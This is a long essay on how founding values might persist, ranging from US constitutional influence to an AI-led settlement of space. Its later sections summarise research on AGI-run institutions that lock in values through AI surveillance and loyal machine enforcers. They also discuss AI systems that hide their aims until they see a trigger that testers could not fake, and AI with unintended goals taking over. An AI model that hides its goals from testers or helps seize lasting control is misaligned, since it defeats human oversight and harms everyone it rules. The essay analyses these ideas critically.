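The framers' best-known invention was the presidential system, in which voters choose a head of government for a fixed term and the legislature cannot remove him merely because it dislikes his policies. Latin American countries adopted it after independence, often together with American-style federalism. *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution* (Law and Versteeg, 2012) cites a history that found large parts of Argentina's constitution of 1853 and Brazil's of 1891 were copied word for word from the American text. Many of the new presidencies turned into dictatorships, which damaged the system's reputation elsewhere.

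Liberia copied the American arrangement most closely. The American Colonization Society settled freed slaves and other Black Americans there from the 1820s, and a Harvard law professor helped write the constitution of 1847. The settlers borrowed the American founders' bill of rights and also their treatment of native people. The settlers and their descendants, a small minority, ruled the Indigenous majority until a coup in 1980.

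To see whether such copying continued, Law and Versteeg coded 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2006. They recorded which of sixty provisions, nearly all of them rights, each one contained, and measured similarity as a correlation. Two constitutions score 1 if they contain exactly the same provisions, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if each contains exactly what the other omits. The average similarity to the American constitution was 0.30 in 1946, peaked at 0.31 in 1981 and fell to 0.26 in 2006. The constitutions of American allies, defined as countries that sent troops to Afghanistan in 2001 or Iraq in 2003, were no more similar to the American one than those of other countries.

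Federalism and presidentialism also declined. The share of countries that were federal peaked at about 22 per cent in the early twentieth century and fell to about 12 per cent by the 1990s. Roughly half of the world's democracies now have parliamentary systems. Judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws that violate the constitution, became more common. Only 25 per cent of constitutions explicitly provided for it in 1946, but 82 per cent did by 2006. Since the mid-1990s, however, most constitutions have given this power to a special constitutional court, as Austria did in the 1920s, rather than to the ordinary courts, as the United States does.

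Part of the fall in similarity comes from how the score works. The American constitution has 21 of the sixty provisions, and the average constitution now has 34. If a new constitution copied all 21 and added 13 others, its score would be only 0.64. A country's score can therefore fall because it adds rights, even if it keeps all the American ones.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2012) made this objection in *Comments on Law and Versteeg's The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution*. They compared Law and Versteeg's approach to judging a typewriter's influence by how many features of a modern computer it has. When they looked only at rights that at least a quarter of constitutions had included before 1850, they found that the world's constitutions have become more like the American one. They also found traces of direct copying. Thirty per cent of the constitutions that set a minimum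 age for the head of state use the American figure of 35, and a quarter of those written since 1990 contain the words "We the People".

Shared details like these are good evidence of borrowing, because drafters would have no particular reason to choose 35 independently. But an age limit is hardly a founding value. Similarity on the older rights also increased only slightly. In Latin America the average score rose from −0.04 in the nineteenth century to 0.04 in the twentieth, so a drafter's choice among those rights still has almost no relationship to the framers' choice. Both sides also compare texts, which can differ greatly from practice. The Soviet constitution of 1936, for example, promised freedom of speech that citizens did not have.

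Elkins and his colleagues found that Latin American constitutions most resembled the American one in the mid-nineteenth century, when the United States was still a middling power, and that the resemblance declined as the country became dominant. Latin Americans had copied the American constitution as an example of a successful revolution against a European empire, and the example lost some of its appeal once the United States was itself the strongest power in the region.

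### Japan and West Germany

After 1945 the United States could write the rules for defeated countries directly. In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, gave his staff a week to draft a constitution. *Constitution Making in Occupied States* (2008), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that the Americans proposed a parliamentary government with a single chamber rather than their own system. Japanese officials secured a second chamber and removed a clause that would have made the state the ultimate owner of all land.

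The result owed a good deal to Japan's 1889 constitution. A companion paper, *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008), checked which of 112 topics each constitution covered. The 1946 text agreed with the American constitution on 73 per cent of them and with the 1889 one on 81 per cent. On rights alone, the 1889 constitution was the closest of the 63 then available, and the American one came sixth. The American staff also added a guarantee of equality between the sexes, which the United States Constitution has never contained. That guarantee reflected the ideals of some Americans of the 1940s, not those of the framers.

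In West Germany the occupiers wrote less of the constitution. In 1948 the United States, Britain and France told the leaders of the German states to produce a democratic, federal constitution that protected individual rights. German delegates then wrote the Basic Law of 1949, drawing on Germany's constitutions of 1849 and 1919. They chose a chancellor who answers to parliament and a special constitutional court. They also forbade any amendment that would abolish federalism or democracy, or weaken the principle of human dignity. This limit is stricter than any the American framers set, and the delegates wrote it in response to Germany's recent past.

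The postwar constitutions of Japan and Germany have lasted, but they are unusual. Elkins and his co-authors counted 107 military occupations since 1789, of which only 26 produced a new constitution. Those constitutions had a life expectancy of 13 years, against 17 for constitutions generally. Of the few that outlived the occupation, half were gone within two years. Japan and Germany had both had parliaments and competing parties before the war, and American troops protected them from outside threats for decades afterwards. Iraqis wrote their 2005 constitution with American forces in the country, but the American constitution ranked 176th of 191 in similarity to it on rights.

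### Rivals abroad and changes at home

Even at the height of its power, the United States could remake only countries that it had defeated or that wanted its help. By the 1950s about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments, which had their own model to export. Russia has left behind more occupation constitutions (14) than the United States (9). After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, neither country could destroy the other without risking its own destruction.

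The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed the main rival, and dozens of countries then wrote new constitutions. This gave the American model its best chance yet to spread, but constitutions on average became less similar to the American one during the 1990s. Most of the former Soviet bloc divided power between a president and a prime minister. These countries did adopt competitive elections and guarantees of free speech, at least on paper, and American power probably helped. But Britain and France had developed versions of the same ideas, so the American founders don't deserve all the credit. China stayed communist, and its economy is now larger than the American one after adjusting for price differences.

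American values also changed as American power grew. The constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when it allotted seats in Congress, and it required states to return people who escaped slavery. Ten of the first twelve presidents owned slaves. Slavery grew with the country until the Civil War ended it in 1865. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred racial discrimination in voting, but southern states evaded it until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Women won the vote nationwide in 1920.

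Many of the reformers argued that these changes fulfilled the founders' promise that all men are created equal. But the Confederates also claimed to be defending the founders, and the text of the Constitution supported them on slavery. This is the conflict between American traditions that Smith described. If the founders' values had spread in full to the rest of the world in 1800, slavery would have spread with them.

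### Could the founders still win?

The framers' values might still last a very long time if, as in MacAskill's scenario, the United States is the first to build AI far beyond human ability. In the Forethought essay, he says a government could train artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work, to uphold a constitution. The government would give the AGI control of the police and armed forces, and keep the original version to check later ones against. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

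The comparison overstates the framers' influence. The AGI would enforce the constitution as the AGI's makers understood it at the time of training, and Madison himself would probably have objected to some of what it now means. If a machine had enforced the constitution from 1790, it would have gone on returning people who escaped from slavery. The most important founders would be the people who wrote the AGI's instructions, and the framers would matter only as far as they had influenced those people.

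MacAskill's scenario therefore assumes that American leaders would still hold liberal values at that moment and would agree to be bound by them. The framers accepted limits on power partly because no state was strong enough to coerce the others. A government with far better AI than anyone else would have less need to compromise.

It also assumes that a lead in AI would become lasting dominance. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and produced more than a quarter of the world's output, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. MacAskill expects AI to improve so quickly that even a small lead could soon become decisive, in which case the atomic precedent is a poor guide.

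Even if all this happened, it would be unclear how much the framers were responsible. Canada and Australia became liberal democracies without the American constitution, so a different founding in the same thirteen colonies might also have led to a liberal superpower. The framers' clearest contribution may have been to join the states under one government strong enough to survive. Without that government, North America might have become several medium-sized countries, as Spanish America did, with perhaps none of them able to lead in AI.

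## Could the first to settle space with AI keep everyone else out?

The United States grew dominant in a world where other powers already held most of the land and industry, but nobody yet holds any beyond Earth. If AI and robots could build an industry there without human workers, one country or company might claim most of the Solar System before its rivals had properly started, and then send spacecraft to other stars. Whether latecomers would find anything left depends on how fast that industry grew and how easily its owner could hold what it had claimed.

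### An industry that builds itself

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a shortage of workers has always slowed industrial growth, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If AI could direct robots that did nearly all physical work, robots could build the factories that made more robots, and this limit would disappear.

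MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast automated industry could grow in two ways. Large factories take one to three years to build, though Tesla's in Shanghai took ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and spent three-quarters of their capacity doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. The second estimate, based on what robots could earn, is much faster. A robot that replaced a worker on $50,000 a year and worked five times the hours could earn $250,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in under six months. But this assumes that the price of the work doesn't fall as robots multiply, so it describes the start of the boom better than its later years.

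In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill even discuss the case for weekly doubling. Fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, so physics does not rule out the same rate for a complicated machine. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) objects that similar work by the physicist Damon Binder shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is, and the same objection applies to the fruit fly example.

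People now use about 0.01 per cent as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. Industry could therefore double about 13 times before it used as much as the planet receives. Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, which leaves room for another 31 doublings in space. To grow that much, industry would have to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. All these doublings would take about 44 years at one a year, and less than four years at one a month.

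### What a head start is worth

Suppose two groups start at the same size and have the same doubling time, d, but one starts later by a lag, L. The leader is always 2^(L/d) times as large as its rival. If they expand until nothing is left to claim, and each keeps whatever it reaches first, they divide the total in that ratio. The table shows the result for a lag of one year.

| Doubling time | Leader's size compared with its rival's | Leader's share of everything claimed |
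|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

A rival's share depends on how many doublings happen during its lag. Even if both sides double every month, a rival one month behind still gets a third of everything.

The ratio also stays constant while both keep growing, so expanding into space doesn't by itself enlarge a lead. Tom Davidson makes this point in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He thinks that grabbing space resources could let a country lock in its dominance, but could make it dominant only if the contest is winner-takes-all. He asks whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the Solar System. On the simple model, such a country is 1.5 times as large as everyone else combined and needs to be nine times as large. That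 takes a lead of about 2.6 doublings, or about two and a half years if industry doubles yearly and eleven weeks if it doubles monthly.

A lead would widen if larger economies grew faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy of size e^(t²), where t is time. A group one unit of time ahead has an economy about 20 times as large as its rival's when the rival is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when the rival reaches t = 2.

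One published scenario considers a head start in building a Dyson swarm. It builds on a plan in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which robots take Mercury apart for material and 99 per cent of the mining happens in the last four of the plan's 31 years. In the scenario, a company spends $500 million to start a swarm from asteroid material. A rival that reacts four years later needs about 80 times as much equipment to catch up, costing $40 billion, and one that reacts after five years needs about 150 times as much. These multiples imply that the swarm doubles roughly every eight months.

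But $40 billion is less than a fifth of what the Apollo programme cost in today's money, so a large state could afford it. In the scenario, nobody could build and launch that much equipment in time, which is plausible but harder to calculate. The scenario also gives a thousandth of a full swarm 700 million times more energy than Earth, which can't be right. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a thousandth of that is about 19 billion times the energy people use now, or about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Either way, the swarm would have far more energy than any economy on Earth, so the mistake doesn't change the argument.

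### Would rivals wait?

The obvious reply is that no capable rival would wait a year if that delay would shut it out of space. Machines that could copy themselves on asteroids could probably do so on Earth too, so every country that had them would already be racing. Rivals could also buy, copy or steal the technology, which may be much easier than developing it, according to *To reduce astronomical waste*, a LessWrong post about when to launch interstellar probes.

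AI could make it harder to copy a leader's research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter argues that leaks would stop once AIs did all the sensitive research, because spies would have no employees to recruit. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if other countries neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. That last condition would be hard to meet, because a small nation visibly about to overtake the world would give every other country a reason to do both.

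The contest might also end before it reaches space. Earth has room for thirteen doublings, and a leader 4,096 times as large as its rivals would not need asteroids to dominate them. The writer who proposed the swarm scenario thinks swarms are dangerous, but still guesses that the long-run future has about a 70 per cent chance of being decided on Earth, about a 30 per cent chance of being decided in the Solar System, and almost no chance of being decided among the stars.

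Building in space also starts from almost nothing. All the asteroid material that spacecraft have brought home weighs less than 130 grams, and nobody has made a solar collector from any of it. The scenario suggests that a builder could hide a young swarm behind the Sun or pass it off as a mining business, but its author gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and then only for a short time. Rivals who noticed the swarm could wreck its thin collectors with debris. The leader is easiest to stop early, when its lead is small and other governments are least likely to be alarmed.

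If the leader got through this period, its position in space would start to help it. Solar collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out. An industry already in space also doesn't have to escape Earth's gravity, as anyone launching from Earth does.

### The race to the stars

A group that controlled much of the Sun's energy could send out self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that in less than a minute, the Sun emits enough energy to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes, one for every galaxy within reach, at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

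In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) asks who would win if two groups from the same civilization competed. If a group turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into launch energy, the probes travel at c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. A group that puts 60 per cent of its mass into probes reaches 0.8c. A group with twice the mass can build the same fleet from 30 per cent of its mass, and its probes reach 0.95c. Over 100 light years the poorer group's probes take 125 years and the richer group's take 105, so the richer group could launch nearly 20 years later and still arrive first.

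Sandberg concludes that the group with the most resources wins unless the other side surprises it. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets, but a richer rival that knew the plan could do the same. Interstellar dust also destroys probes that go too fast, and once both sides reach that speed limit, extra resources only allow more attempts. A group that has fallen behind therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret.

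A weaker group can also do well if the leader is careless. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of the Solar System's resources sends probes straight to a target 200 light years away, which takes them 240 years. Its rival's slower probes would need 361 years. But if the rival first spends some years gathering resources from nearby stars to launch faster probes, it arrives after 214 years. The leader could have prevented this by taking the nearby stars itself.

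All these results depend on Sandberg's assumption that nobody can take a star system once someone has claimed it. He reasons that a defender could burn up the resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use more resources than it gained. That threat would not deter an invader who wanted the defender gone.

### Can the owner of a star keep it?

Sandberg's assumption is an extreme case of defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems are probably defence-dominant. If so, whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely.

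The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) tested the idea on a war between our galaxy and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, assuming that both sides had every technology known physics allows. Lasers would arrive without warning, but the attacker would be aiming at positions five million years out of date, so a defender that kept its habitats moving would be very hard to hit. Missiles travelling near the speed of light could correct their course, but even at 0.9c they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender would only have to nudge them aside. Invasion ships would be visible for thousands of years as they braked, and would then have to fight an enemy with all its industry at hand. Millidge concluded that a prepared galaxy could defend itself with far fewer resources than an attack would need.

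*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, lists nine objections to Millidge's analysis but allows that his main conclusion may survive. The largest is that laser beams spread more than he assumed. He thought emitters thousands of kilometres wide could focus on a target a few hundred kilometres across in Andromeda, but an infrared beam from a 5,000-kilometre emitter would be about 12 million kilometres wide on arrival. Hitting his target would take an emitter wider than the distance from Earth to the Sun. A civilization that had surrounded its star with collectors might manage that, but the correction makes attacks between galaxies harder, so it strengthens his conclusion.

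Millidge writes that offence and defence are "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring stars, with a small advantage to the defender. At the nearest star, about 4.2 light years away, the same beam would be only 20 kilometres wide, and a missile at 0.9c would arrive with less than six months' warning. He also thinks that young settlements would be very vulnerable, and he expects short wars early on in galaxies that two groups reach at about the same time.

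In *War in space*, a 2026 talk for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Wiblin concludes that each galaxy will probably belong to whoever got there first, so a relatively brief period of settlement could decide almost everything. That may be right about galaxies, but the first contest would take place inside the Solar System, where light travels between planets in minutes or hours and distance would protect a defender least. A first mover there would have to outgrow its rivals or intimidate them.

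Defence dominance also protects latecomers. If a rival reached even one star and had time to fortify it, removing it would take the leader a lot of resources, however large the leader became. Space would then be permanently divided among several powers, perhaps very unequally, and no founding group's arrangement would become everyone's.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A group might be able to keep power indefinitely even if its first lead is short. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In space, a company with a short lead might use it to occupy the best asteroids, then use the industry it built there to keep others away from the rest.

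The idea works only if the danger of losing power shrinks quickly enough. If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and each later period is twice as long but carries half the risk, their chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, their chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent, and they are certain to lose power eventually. Longer terms of office are therefore not enough. The Puritans of Massachusetts tightened their rules for decades without making their colony any safer, because the danger came from London and from their own children.

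### Who decides the first division?

If settlers can hold star systems indefinitely, the rule for first dividing them matters more than anything that happens later. MacAskill considers three rules. Under "finders keepers", whoever has the most power when settlement begins gets nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever is richest at the time. A committee could allocate stars on some principle, such as equal shares, but it might choose a bad one and have no chance to correct it.

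The table below gives a rough idea of how much the rule matters. As a rough guide, it uses shares of the world's orbital launches in 2025 for "finders keepers", shares of world output for bidding power, and shares of population for an equal division.

| | Finders keepers | Auction | Equal shares per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 50% | 26% | 4% |
| China | More than 25% | 17% | 17% |
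| Africa | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The owners could later trade or give away their holdings, but they would start from these positions. Under "finders keepers", the United States would get about thirteen times as much as it would under equal shares, and Africa would get nothing. The countries with the most rockets therefore have the least reason to agree to a different rule, at least while they expect to stay ahead. A country that was unsure of winning might prefer a guaranteed share.

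In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes postponing the decision. Governments could agree that nobody may claim anything beyond the Solar System without international consent, or that restrictions begin once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. He also suggests giving new rules an expiry date. Intelsat, the international satellite network, began under interim agreements, and countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. Its members began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. The precedent is encouraging, but Intelsat's members shared a service that could grow, and none of them could have taken all of it by breaking the agreement.

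### What the law allows in 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on the subject, and all the major space powers are parties to it. Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, so no country can lawfully annex Mars.

The treaty doesn't mention mining. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, while denying that this amounts to a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison works for a few tonnes of metal, but a company that dismantled an entire asteroid would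 leave nothing of it for anyone else. MacAskill describes the American stance as very permissive and says it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty.

A Dyson swarm exposes a larger gap. Its owner could capture most of the Sun's light without claiming territory or appropriating the Sun itself, because the collectors would be machines in orbit, and under Article VIII a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers.

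The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around operations on the Moon, where others should avoid harmful interference. A safety zone around a scarce ice deposit could work much like a property line. At least sixty countries have signed the accords, but China and Russia have not, and they plan their own lunar base. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have made lunar resources the common heritage of mankind, but the three countries that launch their own astronauts never ratified it.

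American regulation is also patchy. According to the Federation of American Scientists article *There Are Better Ways to Streamline Satellite Licensing*, the aviation regulator handles launch and re-entry, the Commerce Department handles remote sensing, and the communications regulator shares control of radio frequencies. None of them is clearly responsible for approving an asteroid mine. In March 2026 the Office of Space Commerce proposed a voluntary certificate for such missions, which it would issue within 120 days unless it found a reason to refuse.

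A state can also leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving one year's notice. A group whose industry doubled every month would go through twelve doublings in that year.

### Who has both rockets and AI?

Only the United States and China have both large launch industries and companies at or near the frontier of AI. Russia, India, Japan and the European Union can reach orbit but have no comparable AI. Most of the American lead in launches comes from SpaceX. The law firm Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026) reports that the two main American spaceports supported 175 launches in 2025, and SpaceX accounted for the great majority. Early in 2026, Behind the Black's *Rumors* (2026), a blog post, counted 13 launches that year by SpaceX and five by all of China.

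In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so one company now builds both reusable rockets and large AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models but own no rockets. Google is working on Project Suncatcher, a plan to run AI chips on solar-powered satellites, but it needs other companies to launch them. China's AI companies and rocket makers are separate, though its government could direct both.

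SpaceX has also asked for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would run AI. If each produced 100 kilowatts, together they would generate about half a per cent as much energy as people use today, which is far less than a Dyson swarm would. NASA's plans are smaller still. Akin reports that the agency expects to spend about $30 billion on lunar surface missions and infrastructure over the next decade.

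Musk has been open about wanting to found a society. In 2016 he proposed a self-sustaining city of about a million people on Mars. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX was focusing first on a "self-growing" city on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years. Under the 2020 terms of service for Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, customers agreed to recognize Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority, and to settle disputes there by "self-governing principles" that the settlers would establish.

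The clause has little legal force. Under Article VI of the treaty, the United States is responsible for what American companies do in space and must authorize and supervise it, and a company can't cancel that duty in a contract with its customers. Washington could enforce its authority by refusing to license launches, much as London could cut off a colony's ships. That would work for as long as the settlers needed supplies from Earth, but a settlement whose machines could copy themselves would not need them for long.

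## Would the founders' values survive copying and distance?

Human colonies changed because their founders died, many of the founders' children saw things differently, and newcomers brought their own customs. No charter could prevent this, but a colony of machines might avoid all three. Its founders could store their goals exactly, copy them into every successor and admit nobody else. The goals would then last only if the machines copied themselves faithfully, light years from anyone who could correct their errors.

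### An institution that doesn't forget

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The AI needn't be smarter than people, and developers might need extra time after AGI arrives to make it stable enough. They also assume that developers can give the AI the goals they intend, and that one institution starts with military and economic dominance that nobody can contest. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

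The founders would first have to record what they wanted. Writing is a poor way to do this because later readers can't ask questions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined, so readers have to guess. An AGI could instead discuss difficult cases with the founders at length and then judge new ones as they would have. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the founders could leave copies of themselves.

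The record would then have to stay intact. Computers store information as separate digits, so a program can restore a damaged copy exactly by comparing it with others. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong between two checks, and the program restores whatever the majority shows. The majority is wrong about three times in 10,000 with three copies, and about four times in ten billion with eleven. This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy in the building, so the institution would keep others across the Earth and eventually in space.

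An AGI that runs a society has to keep learning, and what it learns may alter its goals even if the original values are stored perfectly. People's values seem to be a mixture of habits and intuitions that experience reshapes, and an AGI's may be similar. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the institution could often reset most of its systems to a state it had already tested. Copies with less experience would supervise the systems that needed long experience, such as those doing research, and could reject their designs. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and see whether they agreed.

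Testing could miss a system's hidden aims if the system behaved well until it saw something its testers could not have faked, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The institution would therefore also need to read the system's internal workings, and Finnveden and his co-authors are unsure how far anyone will be able to do that.

Some disagreements among the copies might never go away. An institution that feared drift above all could keep its systems from considering whatever had caused the disagreements. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and even technology, and the founders' values would survive because it let nobody examine them.

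The institution would also have to enforce its goals. The old order in Quebec and South Africa fell partly because people inside it changed sides. If loyal AGI systems ran the army, the police and the factories, the rulers would no longer depend on people who could change sides, and a strike like those in South Africa would do them little harm. The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person constantly. In 2022, computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and his co-authors expect the price to fall. They think this surveillance would probably be enough to stop people from building very destructive weapons or a rival power, and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The institution would have to prevent refuges like Rhode Island, where dissenters from Massachusetts moved beyond that colony's reach.

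MacAskill thinks a regime might not need surveillance, because citizens designed to approve of it would not rebel. People could choose the preferences of the AI systems that succeed them, and perhaps those of their own children. He imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that developers can give AGI the intended goals and keep them from drifting, though they know of no convincing objection. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could last that long. Billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and an alien civilization would be the most likely thing to end the society's stability. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that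 a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Their more cautious estimate is a probability of at least 20 per cent.

In 2023, Finnveden and his co-authors wrote that nobody had solved the problem of giving advanced AI the intended goals, and that people knew less about predicting and controlling such systems than about predicting and controlling other people. Studying a system's internal workings was also slow, and a team at OpenAI had needed a lot of work to understand one small part of a neural network in detail. But Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution would face an easier problem than competing AI developers do. Human-level AI would be enough for it, and it could ban rival systems, so it could use safe methods even if they were slow and expensive. Its AI's values would also only need to be close to the founders' own. However, developers might deploy AGI widely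 before solving even this easier problem. Finnveden and his co-authors think AI systems with unintended goals would then probably end up ruling the world, and the values that lasted might not be those of any human founder.

### Can machines copy themselves indefinitely?

A probe that settles other stars also has to build new probes, and its factory can deteriorate even if its software stays perfect. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) tries to explain why no alien self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, has been found in our Solar System, for example on Ceres, the largest asteroid.

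He took the idea from biology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are partly made of protein, so they build their own successors. If their accuracy is below a certain threshold, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until the cell can build nothing, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a steady level.

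Kowald illustrated the danger with a toy model in which each generation of probes works 95 per cent as well as the one before. After n generations, the quality is S = 0.95ⁿ, and building a new probe takes 425/(S − 0.1) years. That is 500 years in the first generation, about 1,600 in the twentieth and about 15,000 in the fortieth. After 45 generations, quality falls below 0.1 and building stops. If neighbouring stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000.

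The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent loss per copying. If each copying lost only 0.01 per cent, quality would take about 23,000 generations to fall to 0.1, and the probes could travel 115,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. If errors settled at a steady level, as they do in cells, they would not limit how far the probes could travel.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build such a probe but thinks they would have no reason to. Accurate copying needs more checks and machinery, which makes it slower. Even without errors, slow probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and people who live for a century, or even a thousand years, would prefer quick results from nearby stars. This is a reasonable guess about explorers but a poor one about founders who want their values to last for millions of years, especially if the AGI systems that carry out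 the plan never die.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, rejects the error catastrophe as an obstacle. He proposes error-correcting codes for the probes' instructions, and precise measurement and calibration to keep their machinery accurate. He would also limit the number of generations, as the Hayflick limit restricts how many times human cells can divide. This limit would end a line of copies before it could drift far from the original, but it would also keep the settlement from spreading further. Crossing the Milky Way in steps of 5 light years takes about 20,000 generations, so founders would have to set a very high limit or keep sending out fresh originals.

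The case that software can be copied exactly is stronger. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) responded to the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who feared that mutated probes might consume the galaxy. He suggested using a checksum, a number that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does, to keep altered probes from working. He also pointed out that a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. Putting a probe at every star in the galaxy would take only about 100 billion copyings, 1/100,000 as many.

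A checksum would detect a goal that changed during copying but not one that changed through later learning, because a probe that learns is supposed to differ from its blueprint. To detect that kind of drift, every settlement would need to run the slower checks that Finnveden et al. describe.

### Which copies would lead the expansion?

Some altered copies might still get through. In a 1986 letter described on the interstellar travel blog Centauri Dreams, the science-fiction writer Poul Anderson predicted that errors would build up, with no natural selection to remove the bad copies, until every line of probes died out. A reader of the blog replied that copying errors would start natural selection, because probes that stopped reporting home and correcting errors could put all their resources into copying themselves and would outcompete the rest.

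*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that values favouring expansion, which it calls "grabby", should become more common among whoever controls the most territory. The post quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 1998 that colonists far out on an expanding wave should come to "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

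A small gain in speed could give a variant a wide stretch of the settlement front. In a simple model, each step to the next star takes 1,000 years, including building time, and a variant saves 100 years by neglecting the founders' other aims. While the main front advances a distance D, the variant can cover 10/9 of D in any direction. If it spreads sideways while keeping level with a straight front, it gains √((10/9)² − 1) × D, or about 0.48D, on each side, by Pythagoras' theorem. By the time the front has moved 10,000 light years, the variant occupies a stretch of it almost 10,000 light years wide. Saving only 10 years per step would give it a stretch about 2,800 light years wide. One strain of bacteria took over stretches of a colony's edge by chance alone, but a faster variant would do so predictably.

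Variants might also attack the original probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, start from an earlier model in which mutants consume only the originals. The mutants run out of food whenever the originals become rare, so both populations rise and fall in cycles. Chen and colleagues object that mutants could also mine asteroids. If x is the number of originals and y the number of mutants, the originals change at the rate

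dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx,

where α is how fast originals copy themselves, β how fast mutants destroy them and B how often they mutate. The originals decline whenever y is greater than (α − B)/β. Mutants that can live on asteroids eventually pass that number and stay above it, so the originals die out. The mutants then spread about as fast as the originals would have.

The equations leave out distance. Wiley argues that predators could hardly catch probes leaving in every direction at top speed, since the predators would also have to stop and copy themselves. Unmutated probes might therefore survive at the front even if mutants overran the territory behind it.

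Chen and colleagues advise engineers not to build in a switch that disables mutated probes. They worry that a mutation affecting the switch could produce predators that eat only the original probes, which would end the rapid growth in the number of probes. Their advice suits someone who wants as many probes as possible, but founders who cared about preserving their values would probably prefer a disabled probe to a mutated one.

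The selection argument is weaker if settlers with most goals would expand. The post on grabby values cites Carl Shulman's 2012 argument that settlers who wanted to fill space with happy people would expand almost as readily as settlers who cared only about expanding. Both need resources first and can decide later how to use them. A commenter adds that if probes can travel close to the speed of light, even half-hearted expanders will move about as fast as fanatical ones.

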